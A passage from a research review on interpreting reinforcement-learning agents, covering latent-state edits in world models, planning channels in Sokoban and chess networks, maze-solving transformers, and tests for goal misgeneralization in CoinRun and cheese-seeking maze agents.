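The edits also differ in what they show about a world model. In Cosmos-Policy, Hong and colleagues edited the whole internal sequence except the actions, so the effect had to reach the actions through the representations of observations and predicted futures. In DiT4DiT, they edited only the network that generates actions. The results for both models are success rates. They show that activations related to the disturbance affect how well the robot performs, but an explanation of a choice has to predict which action the robot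 will take.

### The missing experiment

In the closest existing work on an RSSM, Benfeghoul and colleagues adjusted Dreamer's memory before the actor chose an action. But they aimed to reduce uncertainty and did not change any named fact about the scene.

A direct test could use a small DreamerV3 agent like Nijjer's in the lava task, with all weights frozen. It would test whether the agent turns aside because there is lava ahead.

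1. Select moments when lava blocks the shortest path to the goal, and others when lava is visible but out of the way. The explanation predicts that removing the lava will change the action only at the former.
2. In the simulator, replace the lava with floor, replay the preceding steps with the same actions, and let the model encode the new frames. This gives a reference state for each moment.
3. On half of the levels, fit an edit to the differences between the original and reference states, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* did for a disc's velocity.
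4. On the other levels, apply the edit after the encoder runs and before the actor does, while the image still shows lava. Record the action probabilities before and after.

The researcher should edit $h_t$ alone, $z_t$ alone and both together, and follow the agent for several steps. The controls would be a random edit of the same size and an edit that removes a harmless object. The researcher must also copy in the entire reference state. If the agent still turns aside, it would have done so without the lava, and the explanation is wrong for that moment.

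It would also help to run the world model forward from the edited state, because the rollout and the action can disagree.

| Lava disappears from the rollout | Action changes as predicted | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the explanation has support |
| yes | no | the actor does not use what the edit changed |
| no | yes | the actor and the dynamics rely on different parts of the state |
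| no | no | the edit probably failed |

Nijjer's results make the second row a realistic possibility.

Testing how a predicted reward affects the choice of action requires a planner such as PlaNet, because Dreamer's reward head has no influence at the moment of choice. Suppose the best plan that goes right has a predicted return of 8 and the best that goes left has 6. The researcher subtracts a fixed amount from the return of every rollout that goes right and repeats the whole search with the same random draws. The agent should still go right if the amount is 1 but switch to left if it is 3. The threshold may differ slightly from 2 because PlaNet averages over its best candidates. As a control, the researcher would subtract the same amount from an equal number of randomly chosen rollouts.

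A researcher could make the latent edits with the library by Challagundla and colleagues. Researchers have already run similarly designed tests on agents without an explicit world model, such as the one that plays Sokoban.

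## Experiments that alter internal plans in networks without an explicit world model

Nobody seems to have run the lava experiment on an RSSM, but researchers have run similar tests on networks that have no separate world model. These networks learned only to choose moves in Sokoban or chess, or to write out paths through mazes. Some still store moves they have not made yet, and editing a stored move can change the next action.

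### A Sokoban agent's plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agents learn the game by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning they learn from reward which actions to take, without a separate model that predicts what happens next. Thomas Bush and four coauthors studied one such agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's recurrent state has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates three times (called "ticks") before each action.

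Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this game would consist of facts about individual squares. They defined two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction*: whether the agent will step onto this square again before the episode ends and, if so, from which side it will next arrive.
- *Box push direction*: whether the agent will push a box off this square and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

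Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode ended.

A linear probe that received one square's 32 numbers predicted both concepts far better than a probe that received the board itself. Adding the neighbouring squares' numbers hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each prediction at the square it concerns. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved with the extra ticks of computation.

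To test whether the agent uses this information, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They used the probe's vectors to steer the agent off the short route, which it normally takes, and counted a success only if it solved the level by the long route. The edits targeted where the agent walks in 200 levels and where it pushes a box in another 200. For comparison, they also used random vectors of similar length.

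| Route edited | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In layer 3, the box result is more convincing than the result for the agent's route, even though the latter looks stronger, because random vectors rarely worked for boxes (4.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points). For the agent's route, the five sets of random vectors succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since no rate can be below zero, at least one set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes send the agent the other way.

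In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan that the probe decodes also changes after the edit. The probe's reading is weak evidence at the squares where the researchers added that probe's own vectors. But they edited only the first square of the long route, so the network itself computed any planned moves further along it.

These experiments show that the stored plan influences the action. But "it went left because it planned to go left" leaves out most of what we want to know, including why the network formed that plan. The explanation of the maze agent's choice, by contrast, cited something in the world, an enemy.

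### How the network builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answer part of that question for another DRC agent of the same design. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high value at a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction.

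They first tested these labels by setting a channel's previous value to zero and letting the network recompute it from the current observation, which erased only what the channel had carried over from earlier. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

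They then changed channel values at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, with probe vectors | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, with probe vectors | 20.7% |

The highest score is the weakest evidence of planning, because overwriting the next action just before the output is close to choosing the action by hand. The box-movement channels' 86.3% is stronger evidence, because those channels hold moves that may be many steps away. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the agent-movement channels' low score to moments when the agent was pushing a box, since those channels matter only when it isn't.

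The probe vectors did worse than the channels, apparently because the probes also weighted channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 20.7% is far below the success rates above 90% in the table for the other agent, but the tests were different. Here an edit had to change a single action in ordinary play, whereas Bush and colleagues edited a route repeatedly in levels that offered a convenient alternative.

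Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network's weights produce the plan. Some weights mark the first few squares of a path next to each box and each target. Others, which they call plan extension kernels, lengthen the path from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels carry these values back along a path that leads to an obstacle, and the negative values erase the path so that another can replace it.

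When two paths from the same box compete, the channels for different directions suppress one another until one path is left. In a level with two equally good paths, the one with slightly stronger activation normally suppressed the other within a couple of steps. After the researchers set the weights between the competing channels to zero, both paths remained active.

The path channels do not record the length of a path. The agent usually takes the shorter of two paths because the two ends of a shorter path meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the agent take the longer one. An explanation in which the agent compares path lengths would predict most of its ordinary choices correctly, but it would misdescribe how these channels select a path.

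They found similar channels and kernels in four other trained networks. This is not fully independent confirmation, since their paper and the earlier one share an author. Du and Chung (2026), who also share an author with the earlier paper, tested whether AI research agents could rediscover its findings in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave the agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' research question, without the findings or web access. On average, the AI agents recovered 75.8% of the 11 findings. They did better at probing than at interventions, and did not find that the network searches from both ends.

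### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its policy network can also play without this external search, by giving a probability to every legal move in the current position. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can edit the vector for a single square.

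Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether this network represents moves it will make later. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker one does not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the checkmate is the third move. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, its activations for the h4 square might contain information about that move before White moves the knight.

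The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, which strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the altered board and copied the vector for one square at one layer into the run on the original board. They then measured the fall in the log-odds of the correct first move, where a move with probability $p$ has log-odds

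$$
\log \frac{p}{1-p} .
$$

Copying the vector for the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares that were neither a destination of the first or third move nor altered on the board, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

This evidence alone leaves some doubt about what the edit removed, because the vector for h4 may hold facts about the current board, such as which pieces attack h4, as well as a foreseen rook move. Jenner and colleagues therefore also looked at how information leaves that square. One attention head (a component that moves information between squares) often carries it from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Cutting this link lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting all 4,095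 other links in the same head. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. The seventh appears to be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead, since a probe could still find some information about it, but with low accuracy. The results for the fifth move depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Copying the vector for its destination square had a strong effect when both of the opponent's replies captured on the square Leela had just moved to, but hardly any when the fifth move recaptured on the square of the opponent's second reply.

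Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Replacing the vector for the third move in one line often made Leela favour the first move of the other line. This comes closer to explaining Leela's choice, because weakening one foreseen line shifts the choice towards its rival.

An explanation that also cites the opponent's reply has less support. Probes could find information about the replies, but copying the vectors for their destination squares had no significant direct effect unless those squares were also destinations of Leela's own moves. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces calls for a knight sacrifice, and might store the rook's square as part of that pattern.

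### When Leela foresees the right line and plays something else

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions where look-ahead seems to work but does not determine the move. They fed the activations from each layer directly to the network's output stage, which shows what move the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate.

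Repeating the 2024 tests on forgotten puzzles gave a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination still had an unusually large influence, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting the link between the two squares reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

That is a fall of about 1.8 in log-odds, nearly as large as the average effect of copying the third-move vector in the solved puzzles. The foreseen checkmate has a large effect by this measure, but the network preferred another move both before and after the cut. Even small influences can change log-odds, so a change in them is not evidence that an influence decided the choice.

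The claim that a network played a move because it foresaw a particular line therefore needs a stricter test, namely whether removing the line changes the move the network actually plays. Sandmann and colleagues ran a similar test one layer before the end, on forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first. Cutting the link displaced that move in 29.9% of cases. In the rest, the move stayed first, perhaps because other components carried the same information.

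Sandmann and colleagues propose a different explanation for the moves that replace the correct ones. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. They found that late layers increasingly favour safe play, and suggest that this learned preference overrides the foreseen line. To test this, they edited layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, far more than expected from random edits.

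But the edit may do more than remove an override. On a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had previously solved, and it failed 129 that the network had solved before the edit. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so reducing the network's preference for safety would help with many of them regardless of what caused the original mistake. The result is good evidence that this preference contributes to these mistakes, but weaker evidence that it displaced a particular solution.

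In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in a newer Leela network. The network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. By weakening individual features, they traced the error to excessive weight on defensive considerations around one pawn. They examined only one position in this account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

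The overrides resemble the failure of the DreamerV3 agent whose actor chose badly despite accurate reward predictions. In both cases, the network contains a correct forecast but doesn't act on it. Explaining Leela's choice in a forgotten puzzle by citing the line it predicted would describe a real part of the computation, but one that made the move it played less likely.

### Adding and removing connections in a maze

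In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited a network's representation of its current environment rather than its plan. Their transformers read a maze as text that lists the pairs of connected neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the target. The transformers then write out the path cell by cell.

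A sparse autoencoder trained on the activations after the first layer learned features for individual connections. In one network, Terry, each connection had one feature. In another network, Stan, each connection had its own feature and a second one shared by all connections.

The researchers added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed, at every semicolon, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the network then wrote the correct path for the altered maze. Adding generally worked better than removing. In Stan, adding succeeded in 35% of cases and removing never did.

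The length of the input explains Stan's failure. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route from start to target, and removing a connection from that route would leave no solution. A removal test therefore needs a maze with an extra connection, which makes the text longer than any Stan saw in training. Stan learned a separate code for each position in the text, and it fails on longer texts even when nobody edits the model. So its score of zero is not evidence about whether removing a feature can work.

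This doesn't explain the asymmetry in Terry, which encodes positions differently and can handle some longer texts. Spies and colleagues suggest that the general pattern may arise because the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on the absence of such signs. Duplicate information could also produce the pattern, since the edits changed only the semicolons and left the names of the two cells next to them in the text. If either copy is enough, as when $h$ and $z$ both record the enemy, removing one has no effect.

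Removing an object from an agent's latent state carries the same risks. If the removal fails, the agent may not use the object, another copy may have survived, or the agent may already have been behaving abnormally in the test scene. Checking the unedited agent's behavior in that scene tests the last possibility. The lava experiment should also include the reverse edit, which adds lava to the latent state when the path is clear. If adding lava makes the agent turn aside but removing it has no effect, a surviving copy in $h_t$ or $z_t$ is a likely explanation.

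The results from Stan also complicate the advice to compare an edited state with one that the model produces from a real altered scene. Adding connections by editing sometimes gave Stan a maze that it could solve but could not have handled as text. In those cases the real scene would have been a poor standard, because the network fails on it for unrelated reasons.

Replacing a whole hidden state requires no search for features, but we learn less from it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing one of a recurrent maze solver's hidden states with the corresponding state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43–56 percentage points. The network evidently needs the right state, but showing that the copied state gave it a different map would require checking whether the new paths fit the maze the state came from.

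### How far this carries over to agents with a world model

The Sokoban experiments show that editing an agent's representation of the future can steer it as the researcher intended for a whole episode. They had two advantages that an experiment on Dreamer would lack. Unlike an RSSM's state, the DRC agent's state is laid out like the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each square, much as with the cheese-seeking maze agent. Sokoban and chess also show the whole board and have no random events, so the networks do not have to remember hidden objects or allow for several possible outcomes.

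The agents' training also differs. Reward for good actions shaped the DRC agent's recurrent state directly, which encouraged the network to store a plan there. Dreamer's world model stays fixed while its actor learns, so training does little to encourage its latent state to encode the actor's future moves. If Dreamer's actor plans at all, the plan is more likely to form in the actor's own layers, as it seems to in Leela's policy network. Removing lava from $(h_t, z_t)$ would still be a sensible test of whether the agent avoids lava, but testing whether it turned because it had planned a way round would probably require editing the actor.

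PlaNet's planner explicitly generates candidate action sequences and their predicted rewards, so a researcher doesn't need a probe to find the plan. Agents that combine a learned policy with a search fall between PlaNet and networks whose plans must be found with a probe. The full Leela engine is one example, although it searches with the exact rules of chess rather than a learned model. When Sandmann and colleagues limited the engine to a single position, it played the policy network's preferred move, including the mistakes in forgotten puzzles. Given enough search, it found the correct moves. Whether a foreseen line explains such an agent's move can depend on how long the agent was allowed to search.

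## Finding out which goal an agent pursues by editing its representations

The Sokoban and chess experiments show what a network is going to do, but different goals can lead to the same actions. Suppose an agent learns a platform game in which a coin always lies at the right end of the level. It may have learned to seek the coin or to reach the end. Both goals call for the same actions in every training level, so we can't tell from its behaviour in training which one it has.

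Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment in CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places after training, the agent still dodged competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

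Scores alone can hide the problem because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, meant to show how often accidental hits occur, got it in 55.50%.

A few informative levels can change what an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which levels are informative. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the rival goal. A level cannot distinguish the two if

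$$
\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),
$$

which means that every policy that is best for the rival goal is also best for the true one. Training in such a level never penalises the rival goal. A latent edit faces a similar requirement: to be informative, it has to create a state in which the two goals call for different actions.

### Redirecting an agent that looks for cheese

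Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Ulisse Mini and five coauthors studied one that was trained with the cheese always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no explicit world model, and it chooses each step from a single image.

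When the cheese is not in the corner, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances. One of these, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the walking distance, so the agent may pursue cheese partly because it appears nearby in the image.

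About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. The team inspected these channels and found 11 that track the cheese's location. Copying in the values of those 11 from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

Another of their measurements is less favourable. They averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

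| Channels copied | From mazes with cheese in the same place | From random mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Small averages are unsurprising, since there is probably only one sensible direction to move from most squares. But about 70% of the cheese channels' effect remained when the cheese's location was the same, so these channels seem to carry other information too.

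The most striking edit changed a single number. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure this control, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed

$$
P = \Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t},
$$

the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for the $t$ steps on the shortest path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. These are probabilities per step, not success rates. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at each of ten steps would walk straight to the target only 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive by a detour.

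The edits were worst at steering the agent to targets far from the path between its starting corner and the top right. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways that the team did not find.

They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In some mazes, the agent then behaved exactly as if there were no cheese. The vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. (This limit comes from examples, not from a systematic measurement.)

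The limit suggests that subtracting the vector erases the information that there is cheese at a particular place. If it reduced the agent's desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is. The edit therefore changes something like a belief and may leave the goal unchanged.

Adding the cheese vector had no effect, whereas Spies and colleagues had more success adding connections to a maze than removing them. The two results are compatible because Spies and colleagues added connections that the maze lacked. The cheese was already present, so a stronger signal for it may make no difference. Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with a version that had a path further into the corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

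The closest later work is a partial replication. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a new maze network with layers that are easier to analyse. Their probes detected cheese at one chosen position almost perfectly. The agent could still solve mazes after they removed all but the two strongest filters for each channel, so a small part of the network is enough for the task. They did not try to redirect the agent by editing the cheese's position.

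### When there may be no coin to edit

A CoinRun agent may have no signal for the coin comparable to the cheese signal that researchers can change in the maze network. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found indirect evidence of this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, while studying when such an agent should ask for help. They trained two helper policies on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a helper chose between the original agent's action and an expert agent's. One helper received the game image, and the other received only the activations in the original agent's second-to-last layer.

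| The helper's input | Asks for help with a coin in view | Asks for help without a coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that received the activations asked for help mostly near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That may be right, but the helper might also have ignored a coin signal because it could do well without one. Coins often lay on ledges, and this helper performed far better than the methods that did not train on the test levels. The activations also came from a late layer, and an earlier one might still represent the coin.

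Another CoinRun network does seem to have a coin feature, which the 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision* identifies in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, ran this published network on levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coins too. When they repeated the search for features on such levels, several features responded to coins, but none did so regardless of the surroundings. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the original article, replied that the search might have missed the coin feature because it selects the features that matter most on the levels it analyses. It is therefore still unclear whether these agents lose track of a moved coin or detect it and ignore it.

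Suppose a researcher tries to move the coin in an agent's latent state and the action doesn't change. If the state represents the coin and the edit changed its represented position, the agent is indifferent to where the coin is. If the state has no coin feature, the result doesn't show how the agent would treat a coin it could detect. A search procedure may still return a "coin direction" in that case, and moving the state along it may change the action by disturbing something else.

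The edit may also have missed a second representation. *Understanding RL Vision* changed a network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws, which raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%. Making the buzzsaws invisible in the game raised the share to 32.20%, so the edited network must still have been detecting many of them.

### Editing beliefs and editing rewards

An agent that misses the coin may also have the right goal but a mistaken belief about where the coin is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this in grid worlds by decoding the agent's map of its surroundings and judging the agent's actions against that map instead of the true one.

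An agent that plans before it acts has fairly separate components for beliefs and goals. The latent state represents where things are, and the reward head (with a value head, if the planner uses one) determines which imagined futures score well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if the reward model is biased, improving the transition model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

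A researcher can therefore run two different tests on a planner such as PlaNet. Moving the coin in the latent state, with the reward head unchanged, tests whether the agent's existing goal depends on the coin. Changing the reward head to predict a reward at the coin tests whether the planner will pursue a goal the researcher has supplied. If an agent that used to head for the end of the level goes to the coin after the second edit, the edit has given it a new goal, and the result is no evidence that it was pursuing the coin before.

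Dreamer's actor doesn't use the reward head or the critic when it acts, and an actor and a critic can favour different goals. Langosco and colleagues studied a CoinRun agent that has an actor and a critic but no world model. They found that the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to this estimate. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic's values fit the goal "reach the wall", while the actor's behaviour fits "move right", so reading or editing the critic would have given the wrong explanation of the actor's choices.

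### A two-by-two test for a world-model agent

There seems to be no published experiment that identifies the goal of a Dreamer-type agent by editing its latent state. One could run such an experiment by moving the coin, the end of the level, both or neither in the latent state.

Standard CoinRun levels always end on the right, so an agent can succeed by moving right without representing the end. The researcher should first mirror half of the training levels. The coin and the end would still always be together, but they would be on the left as often as on the right.

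Suppose the agent is halfway along a level, with the coin and the end of the level both to its right and clear ground on either side. The researcher edits the latent state to put the coin, the end, or both on the left, then reads the actor's probability of stepping right. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the expected patterns.

| Agent | No edit | Coin moved | End moved | Both moved |
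|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Seeks the end | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wants both, the coin more | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Heads away from its starting point | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the agent that wants both, the log-odds of stepping right are $1.96c + 0.98e$, where $c$ is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and $e$ is defined the same way for the end. The coin's position therefore affects the log-odds twice as much as the end's position.

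Moving both the coin and the end of the level to the left is the most useful control, because mirrored levels produce such states naturally. If the agent still steps right, the edit may have failed, or the agent may be following something else, such as the direction away from its start. The researcher can run the world model forward to check whether both now appear on the left. Moving only one creates a combination that never occurred in training, so the researcher needs to compare those edited states with the model's states for real levels with that combination.

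The four probabilities do not always identify the goal. An agent that values the coin and the end equally would step right with probability 0.50 after either single edit. An agent that seeks only a coin at the end of a level, and has no preference when the two are apart, would do the same. Removing the end from the latent state would distinguish them, because the agent that values both should still favour the side with the coin.

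The single edits may also be impossible. Dreamer's world model learns to reconstruct whole images, including the coin, but if the coin is always beside the end wall, the model needs only one variable to draw both. A probe for the coin's position could then be perfectly accurate by reading the wall's position, but edits would probably still fail, as they did in the version of Othello where each token's cell determined its colour.

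To check for this, the researcher can encode a few levels where the coin is not at the end and see whether the decoder draws the coin in the right place. If it doesn't, the researcher could train the world model on recordings with coins in many places, while training the reward head and actor only on levels where the coin is at the end. This would make a separate coin feature more likely, but it would also produce a different agent, which might not misgeneralize as the original did.

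### A usable handle or a goal

If moving the coin in the latent state makes the agent turn around, the coin's represented position can steer the agent, but the coin may not be its goal. An agent trying to reach the end of the level might use the coin as a landmark, because the coin always marked the end in training.

The evidence for a goal is how the agent behaves after the edit. A coin-seeker should find routes to the edited position from different starting points, accept a detour to get there, and stop looking once it arrives. An agent that used the coin as a landmark would keep searching for the end of the level. The redirected maze agent passes part of this test, since it found its way to many different targets. It often failed to reach remote ones, but it also sometimes ignores real cheese, so these failures don't show that the edit failed to move the agent's goal. They are consistent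 with an agent that pursues cheese only in some situations.

Repeated choices between objects could provide further evidence of an agent's goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach particular coloured shapes, then gave them pairs of objects to choose between, which training had never required. They fitted one score per object for each agent. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

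Their agents generally preferred shape to colour, and preferences from an earlier stage of training could persist after the agents learned a new goal. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found a preference for colour in an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Saying that an agent "wants the coin" may therefore be too coarse if it would pursue anything with the coin's colour or shape.

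Brown and Young did not edit any activations, and their "latent variables" are a few numbers that summarise an agent's preferences, not parts of its network. But their scores might be used to tell what a latent edit has changed. An edit that changes the agent's goal should change its ranking of the objects, while an edit that only moves an object should change where the agent goes but leave the ranking the same.

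## Causal models of an agent built by changing its environment

Brown and Young learned what their maze agents preferred by offering them new pairs of objects. This was an environment-level intervention, which changes an agent's surroundings or inputs but not its internals. Such interventions also work on agents whose weights are private. With enough experiments, a researcher can build a causal model of the agent, made up of a few named variables and rules for how each affects the others.

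### Branching a simulated episode

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, start from a causal graph of the agent and its environment:

$$
(w_{t-1},\, a_{t-1}) \to w_t \to o_t, \qquad (m_{t-1},\, o_t) \to m_t \to a_t .
$$

Here $w$ is the state of the world, $o$ the observation, $m$ the agent's memory state and $a$ the action. Each arrow leads from causes to their effect, and every step can involve chance. In Dreamer, $m$ is the pair $(h, z)$. Moving an enemy in the simulator changes $w$, which affects $a$ only through $o$ and $m$. A latent edit changes $m$ directly.

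The second component is a simulator, for which Déletang and colleagues rewrite each of these steps as a deterministic function of its inputs and a random seed. They can then rewind an episode to any step, change one thing and run a new branch with the same seed. The third component is a reasoning engine. The analyst picks a few variables, such as "the pill is on the left" and "the agent goes left", proposes how they affect one another, and estimates the probabilities from about 1,000 simulated episodes. The engine then answers questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

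They apply the method to six questions, each in its own small grid world:

- Does the reward guide the agent, or something that happens to accompany the reward?
- Does the agent remember a cue internally, or does it rely on its surroundings to preserve it?
- Does the agent succeed across a whole class of tasks?
- What would the agent have done in a different setting?
- Which of two agents leads, and which imitates?
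- Through which intermediate steps does a fact affect the outcome?

The experiment for the first question uses a T-shaped maze with a pill at one end and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained in mazes where the floor type always matched the pill's location. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill location.

| Condition | A goes left | B goes left |
|---|---|---|
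| Pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Experimenters place the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Experimenters set the floor to grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |

Observation alone is misleading here because both agents seem to go to the pill. The last row shows that A follows the floor rather than choosing at random. The value of 0.536 arises because the floor matches the pill only about half the time once the experimenters control the pill. Déletang and colleagues point out that the floor was easy to suspect in such a simple maze. In a richer scene, moving the pill would still show that something else guides the agent, but identifying it could be much harder.

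In the memory experiment, a cue at the start of a wide corridor indicates which end has the reward. The two agents see only one tile around them. One has a recurrent memory and the other has none, yet both reached the correct end with a probability of at least 0.977. The agent without memory walked along the wall on the correct side, so its position preserved the information from the cue. When the experimenters pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability fell to 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other.

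When the second agent was halfway down the corridor, a probe could probably have read the cue from its activations, because the nearby wall was in view. Editing those activations might even have changed where the agent went. Pushing the agent once showed that it had no memory of the cue, which neither of those results would have shown.

### Asking an agent what a plan would do

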